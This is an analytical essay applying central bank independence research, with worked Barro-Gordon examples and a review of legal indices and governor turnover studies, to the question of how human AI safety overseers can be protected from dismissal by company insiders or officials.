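# Protecting AI safety overseers from removal: lessons from central bank independence

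## Why does it matter who can dismiss an AI safety overseer?

An AI safety overseer is a person or body whose job includes delaying, restricting or stopping an AI system on safety grounds. The job brings the overseer into conflict with insiders, meaning people such as a chief executive, founder, major investor, minister or president who have power over the overseer's post and an interest in the overseer's decisions. If an insider can dismiss the overseer over any unwelcome decision, the overseer has, in practice, only as much authority as the insider will tolerate.

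Removal protection is any rule that limits who may dismiss an office-holder, for what reasons and by what procedure. Under at-will removal, the person in charge may dismiss the office-holder for any reason or none. For-cause removal permits dismissal only for reasons the rule names or implies, such as misconduct or incapacity, and not for disagreement over policy.

Economists have studied this problem longest in central banks. Central bank governors help set interest rates, which politicians often want lower, and many countries have made governors hard to dismiss. The reasoning for this dates from the 1970s, and much of it is not about money.

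### Four kinds of overseer

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control over AI requires an identifiable person who can stop a system, and that the power to warn or recommend is not enough. The four kinds of overseer differ considerably in how well they meet this test, and also in who controls their posts.

Staff safety leads are employees who run a company's safety testing or its research on keeping models under control. The insiders are the chief executive, the founders and the executives responsible for products. They control the safety lead's job as they do any other in the company, through hiring, pay, promotion, reassignment and dismissal. In the United States, employment is at will unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. Safety leads can speak out and keep their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment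 stress-testing at Anthropic and stayed there after publicly saying that the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade was above ten per cent. But a public warning does not change the release schedule, and a company can tolerate warnings more easily than a halt.

Board committees and trusts sit above management. A committee of directors may review major releases, and a trust may have the right to choose some of the directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was set up to do. The insiders in this case are the chief executive, founders, large investors and sometimes fellow directors. Shareholders or the rest of the board normally decide who sits on a committee, while a trust's documents specify who picks the trustees. On paper, the board can dismiss the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board did so in November 2023, the chief executive was back within days and most of the directors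 behind the dismissal lost their seats.

Government institutes and regulators test models or enforce rules from outside the company. Ministers, presidents and senior officials usually appoint the head and control the budget. Britain, for example, set up its AI Security Institute inside a government department. The companies have no formal say over the post, but they have a way to influence the officials who do. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, governments depend on the firms they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

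Outside evaluators are firms, non-profit groups or researchers who examine a company's models by agreement with it. The company's executives can dismiss them by cancelling their contract or withdrawing their login. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These commitments make it harder to shut evaluators out but give them no veto, and at most laboratories outsiders can still only ask, warn or publish. Strictly, an evaluator is a safety overseer only where a contract or law requires the company to wait for the evaluator's verdict before releasing a model.

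### Why governments give up control of interest rates

Elected governments do not usually give power to officials they cannot easily dismiss. Central bankers are an exception, and the main economic explanation starts with *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a government with good intentions and good information can still do badly if it is free to choose the best policy at every moment.

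Their simplest example concerns a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build whatever the government has announced, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises even when nobody is short-sighted or dishonest, because a plan that is best when made is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

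Monetary policy has the same structure. A government benefits from promising low inflation while workers and firms are negotiating wages, and then from breaking that promise, because unexpected inflation briefly raises employment. Workers and firms expect this, so they agree on higher wages from the start. The country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. Roughly this happened in many countries in the 1970s, while their governments kept announcing that inflation would fall.

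One remedy is a fixed rule, such as a set rate of money growth. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, notes that a workable rule has to be simple, and a simple rule copes badly with unforeseen events. So attention moved to keeping the judgement but changing who exercises it. From the early 1990s, New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and others gave their central banks more independence, drawing heavily on this research. In most of these countries, politicians still set the goal. The British government, for example, sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it, which economists call instrument independence.

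*The politics of central bank independence* (De Haan and Eijffinger, 2016) notes that governments were also tempted to stimulate the economy before elections and to pay for spending by creating money. It also reviews work by political scientists who doubt that inflation was the main concern. In their account, coalition partners who distrust each other hand control of interest rates to a third party so that they have one less thing to fight over.

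### The model, with numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, gave the argument the form that economists still teach. They wrote it in terms of unemployment. The version below uses output, as Viegi (2012), in *The Barro-Gordon Model*, does in a step-by-step derivation. It begins with the link between inflation and output:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ)

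Here y is output and yₙ is its normal level, to which the economy returns when inflation matches expectations. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they fixed wages. The number a is the extra output, in percentage points, that one point of surprise inflation brings. Surprise inflation raises output because wages are already fixed, so labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more.

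The government chooses π to make the following loss as small as possible:

½π² + (λ/2)(y − yₙ − k)²

The first term is the harm from inflation. In the second, k is how far above normal the government would like output to be, and λ (lambda) is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. A government that isn't trying to win votes can still have a positive k because, as Barro and Gordon point out, taxes and unemployment benefits hold normal activity below its efficient level. They assume throughout that the policymaker wants what the public wants.

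When the government acts, wages are already fixed, so it takes πᵉ as given. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to π to zero yields

π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

People can work this out as well. They expect the inflation that the government will in fact choose, so πᵉ equals π, the surprise disappears, and what remains is

π = λak

Output is at yₙ, exactly where it would have been with no inflation.

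Suppose a = 1, k = 4 points and λ = 0.5, and people believe the government's promise of zero inflation. Keeping the promise gives a loss of 4, but inflation of 1.33 per cent would raise output by 1.33 points and cut the loss to 2.67, so the government breaks it. People who expect this will not accept wages based on zero inflation. The government will match people's expectations only if they expect inflation of 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 per cent. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 6, compared with 4 if the government had been able to bind itself to zero inflation.

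Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed solving this problem by appointing a "conservative" central banker, someone who cares more about inflation than society does. With λ = 0.1, the banker delivers inflation of 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 per cent. Measured by society's weight of 0.5, the loss is 4.08, almost as low as if a promise of zero inflation were kept.

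In theory, appointing a conservative central banker makes output less stable. If an unexpected shock hits output, a policymaker with λ = 0.5 offsets a third of it, while the conservative banker offsets only about a tenth. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. However, Walsh (2005) reports in *Central bank independence* that researchers found little relation between independence and the stability of the real economy.

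If the government can dismiss the banker at will and the banker yields to the threat, the banker sets policy as if λ were 0.5, people expect this, and inflation returns to 2 per cent. De Haan and Eijffinger make the general point that a central bank's dislike of inflation is irrelevant if the government controls the bank, as is its independence if it wants exactly what the government wants.

A banker can also yield partially. Walsh describes models in which policy follows a weighted average of the bank's aims and the government's, and the weight on the bank's aims measures its independence. In the example, a banker who weights both sets of aims equally acts with λ = 0.3 and produces 1.2 per cent. Economists have also modelled a government that may dismiss the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The banker then yields only in extreme times.

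### From interest rates to a release decision

An AI company faces a similar sequence. It promises not to release a model that fails certain safety tests. The promise is easy to make and wins the confidence of staff, customers and regulators. But once the company has spent the money and finished the model, and a competitor is about to launch, release looks better than it did when the company wrote the policy. Investors and partners who foresee this will commit funds on the assumption that the company will release the model, much as families build on the flood plain, and each commitment makes a halt more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years.

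In Barro and Gordon's model, the government shares the public's preferences and still produces too much inflation. The AI case is harder because a company's insiders collect much of the profit from a release, while people outside the company bear part of the harm. This adds an ordinary conflict of interest to the time-inconsistency problem. The comparison is also loose because AI risk has no equivalent of the monthly inflation figure.

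The threat of dismissal can change an overseer's decision. In an example with invented numbers, an overseer must decide whether to block a profitable release that has a probability q of causing serious harm. The overseer values avoiding the harm at 1,000 units and the benefits lost by blocking at 20. The net value of blocking is then 1,000q − 20, so an overseer who does not fear dismissal blocks whenever q is above 2 per cent.

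Let p be the probability that blocking leads to dismissal, and C the personal cost of being dismissed: lost salary, forfeited shares, a damaged career. The overseer now blocks only if

1,000q − 20 > pC

With p = 50 per cent and C = 100, the threshold rises from 2 to 7 per cent. If the chance of harm is 5 per cent, this overseer approves the model despite thinking that the company should hold it back. For-cause protection that cuts p to 5 per cent lowers the threshold to 2.5 per cent. Because the threshold depends on p and C only through their product, guaranteed severance pay that halves the personal cost lowers it as much as a rule that halves the chance of dismissal. Under the same contract, an employee with a large holding of unvested shares is easier to intimidate than one without, because they have more to lose.

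### Two effects of a power to dismiss

The calculation so far assumes that a block stays in force after the overseer has gone. But the insider usually has a say in who the next overseer is, so the power to dismiss an overseer both frightens the incumbent and lets the insider choose a compliant successor.

Suppose that the successor always approves the release. A block then survives only if the insider does not dismiss the overseer, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the condition for blocking becomes

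(1 − p)(1,000q − 20) > pC

The table gives the lowest chance of harm at which the overseer blocks.

| Chance that blocking leads to dismissal (p) | Personal cost (C) | Threshold if the block survives | Threshold if a successor lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 100 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 7% | 12% |
| 50% | 300 | 17% | 32% |
| 90% | 100 | 11% | 92% |

In the last row, fear of dismissal alone raises the threshold to 11 per cent. The prospect of a compliant successor raises it to 92 per cent, because the overseer would be losing the job for a block that would almost never last. The successor matters even without that fear. An overseer with nothing personal to lose (C = 0) always blocks at 2 per cent, but if p is 50 per cent, half of the blocked models are still released.

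Severance pay and legal aid make an overseer less afraid of dismissal, but they still let an insider choose the successor. If a rule gives that appointment to someone else, a block the overseer imposed may remain in place after the dismissal, though the overseer can still lose their livelihood.

Research on central banks makes much the same distinction. *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) distinguishes between removing a governor whom the government sees as a challenger and appointing a government ally. It uses early exits as a proxy for the first and the new governor's background as a proxy for the second. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) summarises the result: both forms of turnover raise inflation, but routine replacements at the end of a term do not.

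Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They identified the changes driven by short-term political aims and classed new governors as orthodox if they used conventional tools and kept their distance from the finance ministry, and as unorthodox otherwise. In the two years after a politically motivated change that brought in an unorthodox governor, long-term inflation expectations rose by one percentage point more than in a comparison group. There was no such rise when the new governor was orthodox. Short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose in both cases, though less sharply under orthodox governors. They suggest that people who have seen one political intervention expect more.

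That pattern is consistent with dismissals doing damage beyond the effect of the successor's views. But the two effects are hard to separate, because a governor with orthodox views may still do what the government wants, and governments choose when to intervene. The statistical controls account for that choice of timing only to the extent that the data show what governments were reacting to.

### Protection on paper and in practice

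De jure independence is set out in laws, charters or contracts, while de facto independence is what exists in practice, as shown by what office-holders do and what happens to them. Walsh warns that the two can differ widely where the rule of law is weak, which is why studies of developing countries often count how frequently central bank governors change instead of relying on the statute. Inside a company, the two can differ even if nobody breaks a rule. For example, a safety lead whose contract forbids dismissal over a release decision may still lose staff and be left out of meetings.

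It also matters whether other people believe in the protection. Suppose the law protects the conservative banker with λ = 0.1 and the banker will not yield, but wage-setters expect the banker to give in and plan for 2 per cent inflation. The banker's best choice is then about 0.55 per cent, and output falls almost 1.5 points below normal. If everyone had believed in the protection, inflation would have been 0.4 per cent and output would have stayed at its normal level. Similarly, if an AI company's investors and engineers assume that the safety overseer will give in, they sign contracts and announce a launch date, and the overseer's refusal then causes a much larger loss than if they had planned for it.

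## How are central bank governors protected in law, and how is that protection scored?

A central bank's charter, the law that sets it up, normally determines who appoints the governor, how long the governor serves and who can dismiss the governor early. Economists have scored these laws for independence, from 0 to 1, in almost every country, and much of the statistical research on central banks relies on those scores. But the governor's dismissal clause makes up 5 per cent or less of the main scores, so a finding that independence lowers inflation may have very little to do with protection from removal.

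### The rules and their purposes

Dismissal is one way to get a compliant governor, and central bank charters contain rules against several others. *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024), a guide to coding central bank laws, explains the purpose of most of these rules.

A president who has sole power to appoint the governor can choose an ally and never need to dismiss anyone. Romelli therefore recommends dividing the decision between separate bodies, for example by having the government nominate a candidate and parliament confirm them. Rules on qualifications also help, because they exclude candidates who have little to offer beyond political connections.

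If the term is longer than the electoral cycle, a new government will often have to work with a governor it did not choose. But near the end of the term, a governor who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever makes that decision, so some laws limit governors to one term or two consecutive terms.

Most central bank charters provide some way to remove a governor, because a corrupt or incapable one can damage the bank's reputation. But if the dismissal clause also covers policy, ministers can use it to press for lower interest rates. Romelli would allow dismissal only for personal misconduct or for losing the qualifications that the job requires. Who decides also matters, because a minister who wants the governor gone is a poor judge of misconduct, and a court or legislature is usually harder for that minister to control.

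Many governors share their power with a board, and staggered terms stop one government from replacing the whole board at once. The seven seats on the Federal Reserve's board carry fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A US president should therefore fill only two seats in a four-year term, although early resignations often create more vacancies. Bans on holding other government offices address a conflict of interest, because a governor who is also a minister can lose the ministerial job over a decision made as governor.

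The effect of each rule depends on the others. In *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024) point out that a long term hardly matters if the government can dismiss the governor at will. Strong removal protection also matters little if the term lasts only a year.

### How economists turned the laws into numbers

Early indices did not cover dismissal. Bade and Parkin, who compared twelve central banks in the 1980s, did not consider whether governments could remove officials at will. Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini (1991) scored 18 advanced economies on 15 criteria, nearly all of them yes-or-no. They asked whether the government appointed the governor and whether the term exceeded five years, but not how the governor could lose the job, so a governor whom a minister could dismiss at will might score the same as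 one whom nobody could dismiss.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) includes rules on dismissing the governor in its CWN index of legal independence. The index covers up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 and has 16 items in four groups: the governor, the making of monetary policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government. The items on the governor cover length of term, who appoints the governor, dismissal, and holding other offices. The index is based only on each bank's written charter, and the paper uses separate measures for what happened in practice.

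Romelli merged the items from these two indices and added questions on the bank's finances and reporting to create the 42-question Central Bank Independence – Extended (CBIE) index. The version in *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. Fourteen of the questions concern the governor and the board, including reappointment, qualifications, staggered terms and the dismissal of other board members.

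*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) extended the original 16 items to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Earlier datasets tended to leave out developing and more authoritarian countries, whose laws were harder to obtain and whose central banks were generally less independent, so the older averages were probably too high.

Coders who start from the same template still score some central banks differently. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) compared several legal indices, most derived from CWN, and found "striking differences" for some central banks. Garriga's scores correlate at 0.91 with the original CWN data, but only at 0.75 with Romelli's version of the same index.

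### The seven-step dismissal scale

CWN, CBIE and Garriga's dataset all score dismissal on the same seven steps. "Executive" here means the president, prime minister or other ministers.

| Score | Current wording | Wording in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No provision for dismissal | No provision for dismissal |
| 0.83 | Only for non-policy reasons, such as incapacity or breaking the law | Only for reasons unrelated to policy |
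| 0.67 | At the discretion of the central bank's board | At the discretion of the central bank's board |
| 0.50 | For policy reasons, at the legislature's discretion | At the legislature's discretion |
| 0.33 | At the legislature's discretion | Unconditional dismissal possible by the legislature |
| 0.17 | For policy reasons, at the executive's discretion | At the executive's discretion |
| 0.00 | At the executive's discretion | Unconditional dismissal possible by the executive |

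The change of wording can mislead, because a law that allows dismissal "at the executive's discretion" scores 0.17 under the 1992 wording and 0.00 under the current one.

The steps are all one-sixth, a convenient choice with no evidence behind it. Adrian and colleagues call the distinctions "excessively precise", because a governor whom ministers can dismiss over policy is about as exposed as one whom they can dismiss for any reason. Yet the scores for those two governors differ by as much as the step from 0.67 to 0.83, where for-cause protection begins.

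The scale also combines the grounds for dismissal and who decides on it into a single score. A score of 0.83 depends only on the grounds, so a law that lets the president alone declare the governor guilty of misconduct scores the same as one that requires a court to confirm the misconduct.

### Three statutes on the scale

The Statute of the European System of Central Banks, which protects national governors in the European Union, clearly scores 0.83 because it allows dismissal only if a governor no longer meets the conditions for doing the job or is guilty of "serious misconduct".

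Under the Reserve Bank of India Act, the central government "may remove from office the Governor", and the clause lists no grounds. The clause's wording merits a score of 0.00, but Cukierman and colleagues gave India 0.83 in all four decades from 1950, perhaps because they read a limit into some other part of the Act. Rescoring the clause at 0.00 would lower India's overall index for the 1980s only from 0.34 to about 0.30.

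The Federal Reserve is harder to score because its chair holds two posts. As a member of the board, the chair serves a fourteen-year term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". That wording looks like a score of 0.83, though the Federal Reserve Act does not define cause. The chairmanship is a separate four-year appointment, and the Act has no clause on removal from it. Cukierman and colleagues scored dismissal in the United States at 0.00 throughout. They also scored the term of office at 0.25, the value for a four-year term, so they were probably coding the chairmanship. Another coder could have read the missing clause as "no provision for dismissal" and scored the same post at 1.00.

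### Should silence earn the top score?

One argument for the 1.00 is that if the term is fixed and no official can cut it short, ministers who dislike the governor must wait or change the law, and changing the law is usually slow and public. A misconduct clause, by contrast, gives them a procedure that they can try to stretch beyond misconduct.

But this holds only where the power to dismiss is absent, and many legal systems supply it by default. India's General Clauses Act gives whoever appoints an official the power to dismiss them, unless the relevant law indicates otherwise. American courts have long applied a similar presumption to federal officers. Under that default, a governor whose charter has no dismissal clause can be dismissed at will.

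Some of the 1992 scores are odd. France received 1.00 for dismissal in the 1980s, when its law had no dismissal clause, but 0.00 for term of office, the score for a term that is under four years or lasts at the appointer's discretion. If the government could end the term at will, the lack of a dismissal clause did not protect the governor. Communist Hungary scored 1.00 for dismissal for four decades, above Britain's 0.83. Turkey scored 1.00 for the 1960s, when it changed governors about once every two years. Cukierman and colleagues accept that "tradition at best" and "power politics at worst" fill the gaps in central bank laws.

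The top score also conflicts with Romelli's own advice to allow dismissal only for misconduct or lost qualifications. A charter that follows this advice gets 0.83, while a charter with no dismissal rule because its drafters never considered one gets 1.00.

The scoring would be more accurate if it gave 1.00 only where the term is fixed and the country's general law does not imply a power to dismiss. Where the law does imply one, the score should depend on who holds that power, and would usually be 0.00. This change would affect few countries today. In a 2025 survey, 93.7 per cent of respondents reported that their governor could be dismissed before the term ended (Central Banking, *Most governors lack legal immunity against prosecution*).

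### How little the dismissal clause counts

Suppose a country replaces at-will removal by the president with removal for misconduct only. The dismissal item rises from 0.00 to 0.83. In CBIE, this is one of 14 equally weighted questions in one of six equally weighted dimensions, so the overall index rises by

0.83 × 1/14 × 1/6 ≈ 0.01

In CWN, the governor's items together have a weight of 0.20 and dismissal is a quarter of that:

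0.83 × 1/4 × 0.20 ≈ 0.04

Giving the rest of the board the same protection would add another 0.01 to the CBIE score but nothing to the CWN score, because CWN has no item for it.

Other questions count for much more. CBIE has only two questions on reporting and disclosure, so each is worth 0.083 of the total score, and the single question on the bank's objectives is worth 0.167. A government could therefore abolish for-cause protection, introduce full reporting requirements in the same law and raise its CBIE score by about 0.07. The change would appear in the dataset as a reform that increased independence.

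Real scores show the same problem. In the 1980s, the United States scored 0.48 on the CWN index and Egypt scored 0.49. On dismissal, however, the United States had the lowest possible score, 0.00, and Egypt had the highest, 1.00. Whether or not those two codings are right, readers can't see the difference from the totals.

These weights reflect researchers' judgment, not evidence about what protects a governor. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights they found most plausible and put half the total on limits to government borrowing. Romelli weighted the six dimensions equally to be cautious. Both choices are reasonable for describing a central bank law as a whole, but they make the total a poor measure of how well the law protects a governor from removal.

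Studies that use the whole index are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about dismissal protection. If a study found lower inflation in countries with a CWN score 0.10 higher, the difference in scores would have to involve other rules too, often those on lending, because changing the dismissal clause alone can raise the index by at most 0.05. If a study found no effect, for-cause protection might still work well, but its effect could be hidden by 15 other items that do not.

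The score for the governor's items alone is better but has a similar flaw. Adrian and colleagues describe a governor who is appointed by the bank's own board for ten years and may hold no other government office. That governor earns 0.15 of the available 0.20 even if the president can dismiss them at any time for no reason.

Under an alternative measure, a governor counts as independent only if the term is longer than the electoral cycle, someone outside the executive has a part in the appointment, and the government can dismiss the governor only for cause. The governor must also be paid and hold no other senior executive post. Failing any of these conditions gives a score of zero.

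This removes the partial credit, but the score still doesn't show how well the law protects a governor from dismissal. In the 1992 codings, Britain in the 1980s had a five-year term for its governor, a ban on holding other offices and a score of 0.83 for dismissal. It would get zero because the executive alone chose the governor, the same score as a country with no protection from removal.

A researcher studying dismissal needs to use the dismissal item, and Garriga notes that components of the index may serve some purposes better than the total. Even then, the effect of dismissal rules is hard to isolate. Cukierman and colleagues found that the 16 items overlap so much that estimates for individual items are imprecise, which is partly why they combined them. When a country rewrites its whole charter at once, later changes in inflation could come from any of the new rules. Separate evidence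 addresses whether the scores predict how long governors keep their jobs.

### Has legal protection grown?

In Romelli's data, the average score for overall legal independence (CBIE) rose from 0.46 in the 1980s to 0.67 in 2018–2023, though the sample also grew from 110 to 155 countries. Romelli counts 370 reforms since 1923, of which 279 raised the index and 91 lowered it. Increases slowed between 2010 and 2015 and then picked up again, with 35 rises and 7 falls from 2016 onwards.

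The trend is less steady in Garriga's larger sample. The world average has stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 since 2010. Of 426 reforms since 1970, 345 raised the index and 74 lowered it. Reductions have become more common, making up 42 of the 174 reforms since 2000 (24 per cent). Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela had large declines between 2000 and 2023. Many reforms that raised a country's total score also lowered at least one component of it.

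Removal protection has grown less than other parts of central bank independence. Garriga finds that the items covering the governor improved in the 1990s along with everything else, but reforms in the 2000s do not seem to have strengthened them. In Latin America and the Caribbean, they weakened on average. The later gains came from the other three groups: objectives, policy-making and lending limits.

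This may be compatible with Romelli's finding that the increases after 2008 came mainly from rules on the governor and board, although the two seem to conflict. Ten of Romelli's 14 questions in that area, such as those on staggered terms and the rest of the board, are not among Garriga's four, so boards could have gained protection while governors did not.

The index can also fall without an attack on the central bank. Romelli links the reductions after 2008 to changes in central banks' role in supervising commercial banks, and CBIE deducts points when a central bank is a supervisor. Adrian and colleagues object to the deduction because there are good reasons for one institution to handle both supervision and monetary policy.

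### What the scale leaves out

Two laws that limit dismissal to misconduct can both score 0.83 and still give governors very different protection. One might require written charges from the president, a hearing at which the governor can answer them, and a court's approval before the dismissal takes effect. The other might let the president remove the governor the same day by signing a decree that declares the governor guilty of misconduct.

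Notice and a hearing force the government to state its reasons and produce evidence, which is hard to do if the real reason is an interest rate decision. Court review matters for the same reason, but its value depends on when the court rules and what it can order. A ruling after the term has expired can bring compensation but can't return the governor to office. The European statute lets a dismissed governor take the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but it would score 0.83 with or without that right.

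Suspension can have much the same effect as dismissal. If the law lets ministers suspend a governor while they investigate, and sets no time limit, they can keep the governor out of office without proving anything. A central bank that meets eight times a year to set interest rates would make about four decisions without its governor during a six-month suspension. The standard of proof is a related problem, because some clauses require a criminal conviction while others may need only an accusation. In the Central Banking survey, 74.6 per cent of respondents said their governor had no immunity from prosecution while in office.

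A governor who loses their salary during a dispute over removal and also has to pay lawyers may accept a settlement and resign, even with a strong case.

The scale also doesn't measure who runs the bank while a dismissal is being challenged. The government gains less from the dismissal if a deputy governor with a protected term takes over automatically. If the finance minister can name an acting governor instead, interest rates may fall at the next meeting, months before any court hears the case.

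## Does legal protection keep governors in office?

Governors become less likely to lose their jobs when a country strengthens its central bank law, although the size of the effect varies with the country's legal and political system. Yet in countries with stronger laws, the share of governor changes that are politically driven is no smaller. These findings conflict less than they seem to, but neither reveals much about the dismissal clause itself.

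### Counting changes of governor

The simplest way to check whether governors keep their jobs is to count how often the job changes hands. The governor turnover rate is the average number of changes per year. Central Banking's *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years* covers 28 central banks in 2022. Four governors means three changes, so the typical turnover rate is about 3/20 = 0.15. A few banks had only two governors in that time, while one had more than ten.

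Cukierman and colleagues calculated the turnover rate of central bank governors for 1950 to 1989 because the law can differ greatly from practice. In Argentina, the governor's legal term was four years, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Governors always did so, and they lasted about a year on average. Argentina's turnover rate was 0.93 changes a year, whereas full terms would have produced 0.25. Iceland, at the other extreme, changed governor once in 29 years.

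"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" suggests that independence suffers seriously once governor turnover passes a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year. At that rate, governors last four or five years on average, about as long as an electoral cycle, and a governor who expects to leave before the government does has little reason to start a policy that takes years to show results. No industrial country exceeded 0.2 over the four decades studied, but more than half of the developing countries did.

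The law explained very little of the variation in governor turnover. The length of the legal term and the decade together accounted for about 7 per cent of it, and turnover had almost no correlation with the whole CWN legal index. In developing countries, high turnover went with high inflation, while the legal index had no clear relationship with inflation. In industrial countries, the legal index was a better guide to inflation than turnover was.

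A low turnover rate is harder to interpret, because a governor who does what ministers want may stay for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this was the case in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain. An example with four invented countries, each followed for 30 years, shows how much the rate can leave out.

| Country | Legal term | What happens | Changes | Turnover rate | Early departures |
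|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | Every governor serves a full term | 6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 10 years | The president dismisses each governor after 5 years | 6 | 0.20 | 6 |
| C | 3 years | Every governor serves a full term | 10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D | 5 years | Obedient governors win reappointment and serve 15 years each | 2 | 0.07 | 0 |

Country B has the same turnover rate as country A, although its president has dismissed six governors. Country D has the lowest rate and probably the least independent governors. Counting only irregular turnover, meaning departures before the legal term ends, identifies country B but still misses country D. In real data, irregular turnover also includes governors who die, fall ill or take a better job. This last problem would be serious for a turnover rate of safety leads at AI companies, since the rate would count those who left for a rival's offer the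 same way as those the chief executive pushed out.

Turnover can also stay flat while independence erodes in other ways. De Haan and Eijffinger found no sign of reduced independence after the 2008 financial crisis in either turnover or legal scores, which makes a wave of dismissals unlikely but does not rule out less visible pressure. *Populism and central bank independence*, published by SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, examines whether populist governments dismiss governors early or change the law instead. Its subtitle describes the result as "legal erosion without governor dismissals".

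### Inflation can cost governors their jobs

A more basic objection to using turnover as a measure of independence is that high inflation can itself cause turnover. Suppose governments never interfered with interest rates but dismissed any governor who let inflation rise above 20 per cent. Countries with high inflation would then have high turnover, as Cukierman and colleagues found in developing countries, even though political interference had caused none of the inflation.

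Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 to test whether inflation affects governor turnover. They found that higher inflation raised the chance that a governor would lose the job in a given year. Once they allowed for this effect, turnover was no longer statistically significant in explaining differences in inflation between countries. They concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of central bank independence. Sturm and de Haan (2001), in *Inflation in Developing Countries*, had already found that the link between turnover and inflation often disappeared when they controlled for other influences. Where the link remained, it depended on including countries with very high inflation.

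This objection seriously weakens the claim that low turnover brings low inflation. It matters less for whether the law keeps governors in office, because that question is about turnover itself, including departures caused by high inflation. The reason for a departure still matters, though. Turnover figures count governors dismissed for a poor result, such as missing the inflation target, together with those dismissed for a decision, such as raising interest rates. For AI, the difference would be between dismissing an overseer who approved a model that then caused an accident and dismissing one who refused to approve it.

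The evidence that inflation drives early departures is also weaker than it first appeared. A working paper, *When is a central bank governor fired?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2006), listed high inflation among the factors that make a change of governor more likely. The published version, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010), dealt specifically with governors who left before their legal term ended, and does not list inflation among the main predictors.

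Vuletin and Zhu split up the turnover rate, which helps somewhat because it separates early exits and the arrival of government allies from harmless routine changes. But early exits are also the changes a government is most likely to make in response to high inflation, so the split does not show whether they cause inflation or result from it.

### What puts a governor at risk

The 2010 study estimated the chance of early replacement many times, using different combinations of explanatory factors, and kept the factors whose effect held up across most of the combinations. The risk rose with the share of the term that had already passed, and was higher around elections and in times of political instability or regime change. The amount of private credit relative to the size of the economy also predicted early replacement, which is odd, since one might expect a large financial sector to defend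 a governor who fights inflation.

Elections and instability give politicians a motive or an opportunity to install a new governor, and central bank law is at most an obstacle. Rueda (2008), in *Breaking Credibility in Monetary Policy*, estimated some of these risks by following 234 governors in 23 Latin American and G7 countries between 1975 and 2003. About 26 per cent of them left in any given year. In years when the country elected its president or prime minister, the chance of departure was between 6 and 12 percentage points higher, depending on the other variables in the model.

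Rueda also counted veto players, the people and institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act, such as a second chamber or a coalition partner. Doubling their number lowered a governor's yearly chance of departure by about 5 percentage points. This suggests that governors are protected partly by other politicians who can block the government, and not by the law alone. Rueda also summarises a 1995 study of 67 economies by Cukierman and Webb, which found that governors were more likely to lose their posts in the first six months after a political transition than ten months or more afterwards. An AI safety overseer might face a similar period of danger after a new chief executive or minister arrives.

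Job security also seems to affect what governors do. When inflation was rising or about to rise, a governor whose estimated risk of departure was 10 percentage points higher was about 7 points less likely to begin bringing it down. That is a large difference, because such efforts began in only 24 (15 per cent) of the 156 country-years Rueda examined. The result fits the idea that fear of dismissal makes an office-holder less willing to act. But Rueda estimated the risk from factors such as elections and veto players, and assumed that these affect efforts to reduce inflation only by changing the governor's risk of departure. Elections could easily make a central bank cautious even if its governor's job were safe.

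### What changes when the law changes

The most direct evidence on legal protection comes from reforms. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Do central bank law reforms affect the term in office of central bank governors?*, found that reforms to increase central bank independence made governors less likely to be replaced. The strength of the effect depended on the rule of law and on political polarisation, meaning how far apart the main parties are.

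The rule of law probably matters because a dismissal clause protects a governor only if somebody is willing to sue or refuse an order, a court rules against the government, and the government obeys. Polarisation could make removal more or less likely. When the two sides are far apart, a new government has more reason to remove its opponents' appointee, but those opponents also have more reason to fight for the appointee. For a safety overseer inside a company, the equivalent of the rule of law is a court or arbitrator that can enforce the contract while the decision on a model is still open. A company that expects only to pay damages two years later may treat them as a cost of the release.

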